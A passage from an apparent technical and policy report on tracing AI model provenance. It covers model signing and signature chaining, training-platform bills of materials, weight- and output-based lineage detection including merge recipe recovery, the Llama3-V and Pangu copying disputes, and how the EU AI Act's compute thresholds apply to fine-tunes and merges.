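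| Intended use, ethical considerations, information about training | 0% |

The 100% figure is not evidence about uploaders, because the generator can fill in the required fields without their help. Nearly every record also has a description, but only 211 are more than placeholders.

The zeros probably reflect the generator too. Meta's Llama cards have an "Intended Use" section, and very likely at least one of the almost 98,000 popular models had one that the generator could have copied. Evaluation metrics are also at 0%, although Hugging Face has a machine-readable field for them. The license and dataset figures are more reliable, since the generator can take both from machine-readable fields. The license rate is far above the roughly 30% for the whole hub, presumably because the study left out models that hardly anyone downloads.

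The study has no figure for parent models because the generator's list of fields doesn't include them. A record generated for Q could therefore contain every required field but no license and no mention of A. Many of the 269 records that tied for the highest score describe quantized copies or other repackaged versions of well-known models. Their uploaders evidently filled in more of the card than most, but the score doesn't measure whether their entries were correct.

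Converting model cards into a standard format makes them easier to search, but it can't supply facts that the uploader left out. To capture those facts, the tools that modify models would have to record them with each change.

### How model signing works

*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) warns that an attacker can falsify an unsigned bill of materials without anyone noticing. A digital signature makes such changes detectable. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-signing standard that Google, NVIDIA, the security company HiddenLayer and others developed through the Open Source Security Foundation.

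The method depends on hashes. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of the text `hello` begins with `2cf24dba` and the hash of `Hello` begins with `185f8db3`. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash.

Suppose A's developer wants to sign a folder with A's weights, settings, model card and license.

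1. The signing program computes a hash for every file. It can split very large files into parts and hash them in parallel.
2. It writes a manifest, which lists each file's path and hash.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key that only the developer has, and saves the manifest and signature together in a separate file. The model's own files don't change.
4. A user's program checks the signature with the matching public key. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

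The user also has to specify whose signature to expect, since otherwise a valid signature from a stranger would pass the check.

Private keys can leak, so many developers use Sigstore, a free signing service that doesn't require them to keep one. They log in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft and get a certificate that expires quickly. Sigstore records each signature in a public log whose entries nobody can later change, and developers can watch the log for signatures made in their name without their knowledge.

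Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates signature verification on one of IBM's Granite models. The check succeeded at first, but it failed with the message "Signature mismatch" after the tester deleted a configuration file.

Removing an ordinary LICENSE file leaves no trace, but if somebody deletes a signed one, the manifest still shows that the developer supplied a license. This is true even for a user who wants only the weights and checks just those files.

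However, correcting an error also breaks the signature. If A's developer fixes the license field on the model card, the card's hash changes and the developer has to sign the folder again. Before users check a Granite model's signature, IBM's *Signature verification* tells them to make sure they haven't added, removed or modified any files.

### Applying signatures to the running example

A's signature doesn't cover B, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore their hashes. If B's maker copied A's signature file into B's folder, the check would fail. But B's maker would normally leave the file out, so users of B would have no signature to check. C, M and Q have the same problem.

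A chain forms only if each maker signs a new statement that lists the hashes of the parent models. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, calls this "signature chaining" and treats it as a more advanced stage than signing files. In the running example, the chain would have five statements.

| Signer | What the signed statement would claim |
|---|---|
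| A's developer | These files, including this license, are A |
| B's maker | B is a fine-tune of the model with A's hash |
| C's maker | C is a fine-tune of the model with A's hash |
| M's maker | M is 60% the model with B's hash and 40% the model with C's |
| Q's maker | Q is a 4-bit copy of the model with M's hash |

A user could hash Q, find the statement about it, and follow the hashes back through M, B and C to A and its license. Hashes are more precise than the parent field on Hugging Face because each one identifies an exact version of a model, and they still work after somebody renames the repository.

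One missing statement breaks the chain. If M's maker signs nothing, Q's maker can still name M's hash, but a user can't trace M back to B and C. Users also need somewhere to look up the statements, because five people publish them.

The standard software, Sigstore's *model-signing*, did not yet support such statements in version 1.1.1 (October 2025). It signs the list of files and hashes, and model card information is planned for later. The chain breaks especially often at quantization, because many people run a quantized copy and never download the files that the developer signed. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap". In an internet draft, which anyone can submit for discussion, Sharif proposes a signed record that links each quantized model to its full-precision parent.

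Some of these claims can be checked by repeating the work. Quantization is a fixed calculation, so someone with M and the same software and settings could make another 4-bit copy and see whether its hash matches Q's. M should be reproducible in the same way, since mergekit prints the full recipe. Repeating a fine-tune is much harder, because it requires the training data and expensive hardware, and even then it rarely gives identical weights. Unless somebody compared the two models' weights, the claim that B descends from A would therefore depend on trusting B's maker.

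### What a signature does not prove

A valid signature proves that someone with a particular key or account signed these exact files, but not that the signer told the truth. B's maker could name an Apache-licensed model as B's parent instead of A, or name A correctly but attach a license that A's terms don't allow, and the signature would still be valid.

The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that signers can lie and expects users to stop trusting those who do. Losing that trust is a serious penalty for a company that depends on its reputation, but not for someone who can open another free account.

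The coalition also argues that signing protects developers' intellectual property. If a developer signs all its models, nobody else can pass off their own model as the developer's. But license laundering usually involves people publishing someone else's weights as their own, and A's signature doesn't prevent that. At most, the dated entry in Sigstore's log could help A's developer show that it had the weights first.

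A signed statement can also go out of date. If a developer had signed the label "4E091" in 2025, the signature would still be valid, although the US government repealed that export classification in November 2026. A signed count of the model's training operations would have remained accurate after the repeal.

### Records written by the training platform

One way to reduce the reliance on developers' honesty is to have someone else write the record. Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, built a prototype at Ghent University in which the training platform does this. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings such as the number of passes through the data. The platform then:

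1. runs the training in an isolated environment;
2. records the settings, software and computing resources used;
3. hashes the inputs and outputs and signs a statement that links them;
4. writes and signs a bill of materials in the CycloneDX format.

The developer can't skip these steps or edit the result. Anyone with the platform's public key can check the record and whether a particular dataset or model file is the one it lists.

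Record-keeping took very little time in the tests. Training took about 13 seconds for five passes through the data and 231 seconds for 100, while writing the record took about 0.4 seconds in both cases. For the longer run, that is

0.383 / 231.2 = 0.17% of the total time.

The tests used small models on a single computer with a consumer graphics card. Hashing a 15 GB model would take longer, but still far less time than training it. The platform reliably detected changes made to the files after training. It can't detect a dataset that is harmful but correctly formatted, and a stolen signing key would let an attacker forge records.

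The main restriction is that developers can't run their own code, because it could interfere with the record. The prototype supports only classification and regression on tables and images, using TensorFlow. Most of the models discussed so far are language models, whose makers often write their own training scripts, so the platform couldn't have trained B.

Even a platform that could train B could miss that B came from A. The record would contain the hash of the uploaded model, so anyone could recognize an exact copy of A. But if B's maker changed a single weight before uploading, the hash would match no known model, and the platform would correctly record the parent as unknown. The platform can verify only what happens after the upload. It also doesn't link the records of successive models into a chain, which Vandendriessche and colleagues leave to future work.

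Merging and quantization would suit this approach better than fine-tuning, since most people use standard software for them and don't need their own code. A hub could offer both as a service and sign the result. The Coalition for Secure AI suggests that hubs could convert models to new formats and make signed claims about them.

Other systems rely on secure hardware so users don't have to trust the platform's operator. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't inspect or alter, and sign a report of what ran there. AICert uses a simpler chip that records which software the machine started with. The table is based on Vandendriessche and colleagues' descriptions of these competing systems.

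| System | What users have to trust | What it records | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | The platform and whoever runs it | Inputs, settings, software and outputs of training | Only simple TensorFlow tasks |
| Atlas | Intel's protected area | Steps in training and use, in a log nobody can alter | Special hardware; no standard AIBOM format |
| Laminator | A processor's protected area | Signed "property cards" about training, behavior and statistics | Special hardware; a format that other tools can't readily read |
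| AICert | A security chip | Training settings, dataset hashes and final weights | Little detail about what happens during training |

AICert comes closest to fitting the running example, because it supports Axolotl, a popular tool for fine-tuning language models. Secure hardware would give developers more freedom than AIBoMGen, since they could run their own code inside the protected area. But it costs more, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from Intel's protected areas. It also has the same gap at the start, because the hardware can hash a renamed copy of A but can't determine where the copy came from.

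### Would the people who drop licenses sign anything?

All these records are voluntary, and someone who wants to hide a model's origin will not sign a statement that reveals it. Supporters of signing reply that hubs, buyers or regulators could refuse unsigned models. The Coalition for Secure AI, for example, suggests that hubs could reject uploads whose signatures are invalid or incomplete.

Requiring only a signature would achieve little, because someone who removed a parent model's license could sign the result with a new account. Requiring uploaders to sign a statement that either names the parent models or declares that they trained the model from scratch would be more useful. An uploader who left out a parent would then be making a false statement instead of leaving a field empty. Where removing license information is illegal only if done knowingly, the statement might also be evidence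 of what the uploader knew.

If a hub adopted such a rule, many hobbyists would upload elsewhere rather than deal with signatures. Some would also object to having their account names in a permanent public log.

The objection is right about dishonest uploaders but weaker for everyone else. The audits of Hugging Face suggest that much of the loss comes from neglect, and software could prevent a lot of that. When someone runs mergekit or llama.cpp's converter, the program already has the parent model's files open. It could hash them and write a statement that the user could sign in a few seconds.

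Buyers are probably in the best position to insist on signatures, because each can act alone. A hospital could decide to run only models with an unbroken chain of signed records back to a developer it trusts. It would miss some good models, but it wouldn't need to catch anyone lying about the other models on the hub. Regulators could require records from companies that sell AI systems, though they would have trouble enforcing this against anonymous uploaders.

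A few large companies already sign their models. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all of its own models that it publishes in its NGC catalog. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental.

Enforcement is further behind. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that companies running models still have to set up signature checks on downloads themselves. The closest thing to an automatic check is a Sigstore tool for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many servers. The tool verifies a model's signature before a program that uses the model starts, but only if an administrator has marked that program for checking. Red Hat includes a version in one of its products. No major public hub appears to require all uploaders to sign their models.

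## Identifying a model's parents from its weights

When signed records and parent fields are missing, a model's weights often still show which model it came from. Comparing weights between models can confirm a parent that the model card names, find one that the card leaves out, and sometimes recover the proportions in which models were merged.

### Why related models have similar weights

Developers usually set a new model's weights to random numbers before training. The finished weights depend on that random start, so two companies that train models of the same shape on much the same text get unrelated numbers at any given position. Fine-tuning starts from finished weights and is usually too short to change them much.

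The simplest way to compare two models' weights is cosine similarity. A program treats each model's weights as a long list, multiplies the two numbers at each position, adds the products, and scales the total to lie between −1 and 1. Lists that differ only slightly score close to 1, while unrelated lists score close to 0 because positive and negative products cancel out over millions of positions. Bin Adil and Aamir found a similarity of 0.9998 between Nous-Hermes and Llama 2, the model it was fine-tuned from.

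Rounding a model's weights doesn't hide the relationship either. Bin Adil and Aamir took a 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B, converted a sample of its weights back to ordinary precision, and compared them with the original. The similarity was 0.998, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Rounding had changed the weights only slightly and in no consistent direction.

### How modelDNA reaches a verdict

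Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, compares a model with a database of 37 base models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. It first reads the header of each weight file to find where each table of weights starts, then downloads 32 blocks of 16,384 numbers from each large table. The blocks' positions depend only on the table's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. For a model with seven billion weights, it downloads 100–300 MB instead of about 15 GB. The comparison takes about two minutes and doesn't need a graphics card.

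The tool calculates four signals from the sample:

| Signal | What the tool compares |
|---|---|
| Sampled weights | The numbers at matching positions, by cosine similarity |
| Spread by layer | How widely the numbers in each layer's tables vary, as a curve from the first layer to the last |
| Small vectors | Short lists of scaling factors and offsets in each layer |
| Singular values | The 32 largest in each sampled layer, which summarize the strongest patterns in a table |

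The first signal is enough to identify the parent in most ordinary cases, but the curves are more useful after long further training. Singular values also change little in fine-tuning. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses a fingerprint of this kind and reports similarities of at least 0.996 between several Qwen models and their fine-tuned versions.

A formula combines the four signals into a probability that the model descends from a given base. At 0.90 or above, the tool names the base as a parent. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports the evidence as suggestive but not conclusive. If it can't calculate a signal, it uses that signal's average value for unrelated models, so a missing signal never counts as evidence of a relationship. If two bases from the same family score within 0.03 of each other, it reports a tie.

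These rules make the tool miss some real relationships. Bin Adil and Aamir accept this because they consider a false accusation worse than a missed match, which leaves a model no worse documented than before. The reports therefore describe weights as "statistically consistent with derivation from" a base and include the scores of unrelated models for comparison. The tool warns of a contradiction only when an uploader has named a parent and the weights clearly point to another.

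### The test on 15 models

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose publishers document the parent in technical reports, release notes or similar material. They didn't use Hugging Face's parent field as the answer key because the tool is meant to check that field.

Thirteen of the models counted towards the score. The tool picked the right parent from eight candidates every time, and the lowest probability it gave a true parent was 0.94. It also scored 107 pairs of models from different families, none of which reached 0.90. The highest scored 0.66, which the tool would treat as suggestive. (Bin Adil and Aamir describe the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty in this test, which doesn't fit that figure.)

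The other two models had been set aside as known weak points for the tool. The first, SOLAR-10.7B, was made by extending a 32-layer model to 48 layers, and the tool reported no match because the layer counts differed. The second was a quantized copy in a format the tool can't unpack. The tool ranked the true parent first but didn't give a verdict.

The tool made no errors in 107 comparisons, which is encouraging, but the test was small. By a common rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3/107, or about 3%. Even a much lower rate would matter if a hub checked everything it hosts. At two minutes each, 100 computers could scan all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face in about 40 days. If the tool wrongly matched one model in a thousand, the scan would produce 2,900 false matches. Asking the uploader to confirm a match would be safer than publishing it automatically.

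### Recovering the recipe of a merge

Merges are harder to identify. In the running example, M is 60% B and 40% C, both fine-tunes of A, so M closely resembles all three.

Because each number in a merge is close to a weighted sum of the parents' numbers, the same is true of a sample, as long as the tool samples every model in the same places. If y is the sample from the merge and x₁ and x₂ are the samples from its parents, then

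y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂,

where α₁ and α₂ are the proportions to recover.

Fitting this equation directly works badly. Two fine-tunes of one base are almost the same list of numbers, so many different proportions fit nearly equally well, and tiny errors decide which one wins. Bin Adil and Aamir solve this by adding the base, x₀, as a third ingredient and requiring the three proportions to sum to one. The base's share is then 1 − α₁ − α₂, and the equation becomes

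y − x₀ ≈ α₁(x₁ − x₀) + α₂(x₂ − x₀).

The fit now uses only the differences between each model's weights and the base model's. Separate fine-tuning runs usually change a base model in nearly unrelated directions, so their contributions are easy to tell apart.

Suppose each model in the example had only three weights:

| Model | Weights | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00, 2.00, −1.00 | 0, 0, 0 |
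| B | 1.10, 2.20, −1.00 | 0.10, 0.20, 0 |
| C | 0.85, 2.05, −0.90 | −0.15, 0.05, 0.10 |
| M | 1.00, 2.14, −0.96 | 0, 0.14, 0.04 |

B and C have a cosine similarity of 0.998, but their differences from A have one of only −0.12. Call B's share β and C's share γ. Each position gives one equation:

Third position: 0.10γ = 0.04, so γ = 0.4.

First position: 0.10β − 0.15γ = 0, so β = 0.15 × 0.4 / 0.10 = 0.6.

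Second position, as a check: 0.20 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.14, which matches M.

The shares of B and C add up to one, so A's own share is zero. This is correct, because A entered the merge only through B and C. With real models, no proportions satisfy all the equations exactly, so the tool finds the ones with the smallest total squared error.

Rounding makes the estimate less certain. If Q's maker had rounded M's three weights to one decimal place, the best fit would be 0.42 for B and 0.20 for C. Across half a million positions, most of these errors should cancel out, but Bin Adil and Aamir don't report a test on a quantized merge.

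The method was tested on merges whose makers had published the recipe. Monarch-7B combines three models in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp mixes two models in proportions that change from layer to layer. The recovered proportions correlated with the published ones at 0.999 for the attention tables and 0.970 for the other main tables.

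Adding a second candidate parent nearly always improves the fit a little, so good proportions don't prove that a model is a merge. An ordinary fine-tune of the same base can show an improvement of about 25% over the best single parent by chance, so the tool calls a model a merge only if the improvement is at least 30%. NeuralPipe's improvement was 78%. Monarch's was 22%, so the tool labeled it ambiguous even though the proportions were right.

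The user also has to supply the right candidates. If someone tested M against A and B but didn't know about C, the best fit would be 0.56 B and 0.44 A, which is not how M was made. A routine scan wouldn't suggest B and C either, since it flags a merge only when the parents come from different families. The method is better at checking a recipe than at discovering one. For example, anyone could test the claim on M's card that its parents are B and C.

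### When the weights are private

Outsiders can't compare the weights of a model that runs only on its owner's servers, such as Cursor's Composer 2. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that needs only the models' answers. The tester sends the same random prompts to the suspect model and a possible parent, and counts how often their next tokens match. The tester also counts the suspect's matches with control models, which are known not to be the parent, to get a baseline rate for unrelated models.

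Suppose a company's chatbot agrees with A on 400 of 1,000 prompts and with the closest control model on 340. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, so the test would classify the chatbot as derived from A. The test also corrects for the number of control models, because more comparisons make a chance result more likely.

In tests on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, 90–95% of the relationships the test reported were real, and it found 80–90% of all real ones. Using more prompts found more relationships but also produced more false ones, because the test picked up weak similarities between models with no common origin. The choice of control models matters even more than the number of prompts. With only four random controls on the more varied of two collections, over 90% of the reported relationships were false. Two medical models may resemble each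 other simply because they share a subject, and general-purpose controls won't reveal this.

Other output-based fingerprints raise similar problems. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible answer when limited to a single token. It reports that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, was as close to an open Qwen model as two samples from one model typically are to each other. The paper treats this as a statistical finding that may have an innocent explanation. By the same method, a model that NVIDIA openly derived from Llama looked more like Qwen than like any Llama model, apparently because of heavy further training. A match in outputs is therefore a good reason to ask a company about its base model, but weak grounds for accusing it.

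### Which model came first

A high similarity between two models doesn't show which one came from the other. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) states that its own method has this limit. The method multiplies together weight tables from the same part of a model, removes a pattern that all trained models of this design share, and compares what remains. Three known descendants of Llama 2 scored 0.995, 0.996 and 0.336 against it, the lowest being CodeLlama, which had a lot of further training. None of seven independently trained models scored above 0.0004. This clearly establishes common ancestry, but the score is the same whichever model came first.

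Obligations pass from a parent model to its child, so it matters which of two models was derived from the other. If model B's maker accused model A's developer of copying, a similarity score would support the claim that A was derived from B and the claim that B was derived from A equally.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, determine direction by adding a third model from the same family. The three-number example shows how this works, with C as the third model:

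1. Start from A and compare the change that leads to B with the change that leads to C. Their cosine similarity is −0.12, because the two fine-tuning runs went different ways.
2. Start from B and compare the change that leads to A with the change that leads to C. The similarity is 0.80, because getting from B to C also means undoing B's fine-tuning, which leads back towards A.
3. The model with the lower score is the parent, in this case A.

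The method gave the right direction for 95.3% of parent-child decisions on 176 language models from 16 families, and for more than 99% when it averaged over every available third model. Two earlier methods were right for 74–77%. The reference labels came from Hugging Face's metadata and descriptions, so some may be wrong. The method also requires models already known to belong to one family. It can usually place a merge of two relatives after their common base, but it doesn't identify which models were merged.

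In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) infer which model is the parent from the probabilities that each model assigns to chosen pieces of text, without seeing the weights. Training a model on a set of examples raises the probability it assigns to them, and its children inherit some of this increase. If one model assigns unusually high probability to a set of math problems, and another does so for both those problems and a set of translations, the first is more likely to be the parent of the second than the reverse.

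Ogawa and colleagues tested this on 25 small family trees they had built. When they had the training examples, their main method found the right parent for 74% of models. With similar examples that the models had not trained on, the figure fell to 55.8%. Random guessing would give about 17% for most of the trees. An outsider rarely has the training examples, so the lower figure is more realistic. The outsider would also need a list of all the tasks used in training, which many model cards don't provide.

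| Method | What the tester needs | What it can answer | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | A sample of both models' weights | Which known base a model came from, and the proportions of a merge | The parents must be in the database or on the tester's list |
| Nikolić and colleagues | Answers from the suspect, the possible parent and control models | Whether the suspect comes from that parent | Poor control models cause false matches |
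| Thakur and Khoury | Both models' weights | Whether two models share an ancestor | The models must have the same number of layers and the same width |
| Li and colleagues | Weights of the two models and a relative | Which of the two is the parent | The tester must already know the family |
| Ogawa and colleagues | The probabilities each model assigns to chosen text | The whole family tree, with directions | No merges, and every model in the tree must be available |

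For models on a public hub, methods that use weights are clearly better than output tests. By comparing weights, Ogawa and colleagues recovered every link in their trees, but not the links' directions. Output tests are useful mainly for commercial services, where no other method is available.

### Llama3-V and Pangu

Two public disputes show how such evidence works when someone contests it.

In 2024, a small team that included Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model that handles images as well as text. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from a Chinese group connected with Tsinghua University. The team replied that it had borrowed only the tokenizer. But Llama3-V could read ancient characters on bamboo slips, a skill the Chinese group had taught its own model using unpublished scans, and the two models made similar mistakes. In June, two members of the team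 apologized and withdrew the model. Bin Adil and Aamir describe Llama3-V as substantially copied.

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE did not end that way. Huawei released the model on June 30, 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. Four days later, a group called HonestAGI posted an analysis suggesting that Huawei had derived the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Pangu Pro MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. Developers can make such a model by copying and rearranging parts of an ordinary model, then training the result further.

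*Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the group's evidence. They measured how widely the numbers vary in each layer's four attention tables, which control how a model relates words to each other. This gave four curves for each model, the same kind that modelDNA later used. Pangu's curves and Qwen's had correlations of 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most other pairs among 12 models had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7. The group also pointed to lines in Huawei's published code that credited the copyright to "The Qwen team, Alibaba Group", as zhangxinyue (2025) reported.

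Huawei denied the accusation on July 5. Its research lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). The lab acknowledged using some open-source code, which it said it had properly licensed and marked. The analysis was no longer on GitHub when The Decoder published *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*, though an archived copy remained. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party was able to rerun the analysis, and the dispute ended without a finding.

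The correlation of 0.927 is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than the number implies. Each curve has only one point per layer, so two models can correlate highly just by following a similar trend from the first layer to the last. This is probably why other pairs score 0.3 to 0.7, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. The copyright lines show that Huawei reused code, which it admitted, but they are not evidence about the weights.

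Two findings support HonestAGI's claim. Tables of weights outside the attention part also matched closely, and the curves had stayed much the same in a known conversion of an older Qwen model to a mixture of experts. Where the tables have the same shape, comparing individual weights would be far more convincing, because unrelated models score near zero on that comparison.

Even a proven match would have had modest legal consequences, because Qwen2.5-14B's Apache 2.0 license allowed Huawei to build on the model if it met light conditions. The dispute mattered mainly because Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own chips.

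### What a known parent doesn't settle

Weight comparisons can't detect distillation, because a model such as D, trained only on A's outputs, contains none of A's weights. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, models trained to imitate another model had a similarity score of 0.002 with it, compared with 0.003 for unrelated models. Comparing outputs might reveal the resemblance, but it couldn't reliably show whether D was built from A's weights or only trained to reproduce its behavior. This distinction matters under licenses that treat the two differently.

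People who want to hide a model's origin can also defeat some fingerprints, so failing to find a match doesn't prove that a model is independent.

Even when a match is certain, someone still has to work out which terms apply. Comparing Q with modelDNA's database could identify A, if A were one of the 37 bases, but it would miss any conditions that the makers of B and C had added. It might also fail to distinguish two releases of the same base. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a fine-tune that matches Mistral-7B versions 0.1 and 0.3 equally well. A tie like that would matter if the releases had different licenses, as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 do.

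The weights also don't record private permissions, such as the one Moonshot gave for Composer 2. Thakur and Khoury therefore warn that their score is "not a legal determination" and recommend checking release records and having a person review the case. If Q matched A, the reviewer could ask Q's uploader where they got A's weights and on what terms.

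## Registers and legal thresholds in the EU, China and California

Comparing weights can show that one model came from another, but not who has legal duties for the modified model. The law has to define when a modified model counts as a new one and who is responsible for it. The EU relies mostly on the amount of training, and China on who offers a service to the public. California has considered two definitions.

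### What EU law requires developers to document

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission explains how it interprets these terms in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Uploading a model to a public hub can put it on the market, and the developer, not the hub, is then the provider. But the Act covers only supply "in the course of a commercial activity", whether paid or free, so a hobbyist's upload may fall outside it.

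According to a European Commission FAQ, a provider must keep two sets of documents up to date. The first is for authorities who request it and covers the computing resources used in training, among other things. The second is for companies that build the model into their own AI systems, and covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical specifications and training data. Under the Act, the second set also includes the model's license.

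This second set is the closest thing in the Act to a safety data sheet for models. However, it is meant for companies that build products, and it does not have to include the training compute. Someone who modifies the model needs that figure to work out their own legal position.

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, offer access for free, and license the model so that anyone can use, modify and redistribute it. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

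Many custom licenses fail this test. The European Commission (2025) doesn't allow licenses to ban commercial use or require extra licensing for products with many users, but it accepts attribution duties and proportionate safety restrictions. In the running example, base model A could probably keep its ban on medical diagnosis and still qualify. Moonshot's K3 license probably wouldn't qualify, because it requires some hosts to sign a separate commercial agreement.

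The exemption makes some sense, since anyone can inspect a published model. But it removes the documentation duty from the models that people copy and modify most. A's developer could publish the weights and a usage guide without telling downstream users how much compute it took to train the model.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become its provider. The Commission's test is whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. One indicator of this is that the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

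Suppose A has 8 billion weights and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, that took

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^23 operations.

Anyone who modifies A using more than 2.4 × 10^23 operations would normally become the provider of the modified model. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same amount of extra data takes more compute.

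The new provider's duties cover only the modification. The provider must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. If the base model posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess and reduce those risks.

If a modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, lower fallback thresholds apply:

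| Original model | Fallback threshold |
|---|---|
| Has systemic risk | One-third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations |
| Any other general-purpose model | One-third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 operations |

The fallback assumes that the base only just qualified for its category, so it is usually stricter than the true figure. For A, it is about seven times lower. A company that fine-tuned A with 10^23 operations would be a provider only if it couldn't find or estimate A's training compute. A base developer that keeps this number secret therefore makes compliance harder for its users but bears no burden itself. The formula above reduces this problem, since many developers publish a model's size and the number of training tokens, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

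Few people who modify models come near any of these thresholds. The Commission acknowledges this and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

### A merge

M, the blend of 60% B and 40% C, shows how far the rule is from much of what happens on hubs. Averaging two models takes two multiplications and one addition per weight:

3 × (8 × 10^9) = 2.4 × 10^10 operations.

That is one ten-trillionth of the threshold, so M's maker is not a provider under the indicative test. Q's maker is not one either, because quantization involves no training.

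The broader test is less clear. A merge can combine one parent model's skill at writing code with another's knowledge of chemistry, which might be a significant change in capabilities. Compute is only an "indicative criterion" in the guidelines, so the Commission could treat such a merge as a new model. But the Commission's FAQ describes the one-third threshold as if it were the whole test. Someone who merged models and read only the FAQ would conclude that merging never creates duties.

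The guidelines do mention merging when they explain how to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. A merged model's compute total has to include the training behind all of the combined weights. This works well for two models with separate origins, but B and C share a base. Suppose the base took 6 × 10^24 operations to train, and the two fine-tunes added 3 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^23.

Counting the base once: 6 × 10^24 + 3 × 10^23 + 2 × 10^23 = 6.5 × 10^24.

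Counting it with each parent: 6.3 × 10^24 + 6.2 × 10^24 = 1.25 × 10^25.

The total exceeds the threshold of 10^25 only if the base model's training compute is counted more than once. Counting it once seems right, because the developer trained the base only once, but the guidelines don't address shared ancestry. They also don't specify who would notify the Commission if a merged model passed the threshold but its maker used too little compute to meet the one-third rule.

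If model D is trained on model A's outputs (distillation), D's developer doesn't count A's training compute toward D's total. If the outputs aren't public, the developer adds only the compute used to generate them, including any it later discarded. The former US export rule was stricter because it sometimes counted the training compute of the model that produced the data.

### Five fine-tunes by five people

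Suppose five people fine-tune A one after another, each starting from the previous person's model and using 20% as much compute as A's original training.

| Fine-tune | Share of A's compute | Share of its immediate parent's total | Total added since A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 16.7% | 40% |
| 3 | 20% | 14.3% | 60% |
| 4 | 20% | 12.5% | 80% |
| 5 | 20% | 11.1% | 100% |

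None of the five becomes a provider, even though the final model has had as much new training as A had in total. The guidelines also do not make clear whether "original model" means A or the immediate parent, but the result here is the same either way.

If one company did all five rounds, the answer might change at the second, when the total reaches 40%. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's successive changes add up, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they do. Nothing in the guidelines suggests adding the rounds together when five unconnected people do them.

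The chain could also cross the line for systemic risk without anyone having to report it. If A had taken 6 × 10^24 operations, the total after the fourth fine-tune would be

6 × 10^24 × 1.8 = 1.08 × 10^25.

The fourth person used only 1.2 × 10^24 of that and may not know how much the others used. A's developer knows its own figure but may never have heard of the fourth model.

It is also unclear who is responsible for the smaller changes. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider is, unless the modifier releases the model under their own name. That exception would cover nearly every derivative on a hub, because people almost always upload them under their own account and a new name. But it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant. The most likely result is that nobody updates the documents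 after a smaller change.

Orrick suggests that the original provider use its license to require reports of modifications and allow audits. This could work for a company with a few business customers, but it wouldn't work for open models, because the developer could lose its open-source exemption by imposing heavy conditions, and people who never accepted the license would ignore them.

The Commission could close part of the gap by counting all training since the last version that had a provider, much as the repealed US entry 4E091 added up private rounds of training since the last publication. Each modifier would then have to tell the next how much compute they used, which no EU rule now requires.

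### Composer 2

Composer 2 is a much easier case. By Cursor's figures, its own training used about three times as much compute as Kimi K2.5's, or about nine times the threshold, so even a large error in the estimate wouldn't bring it below the threshold.

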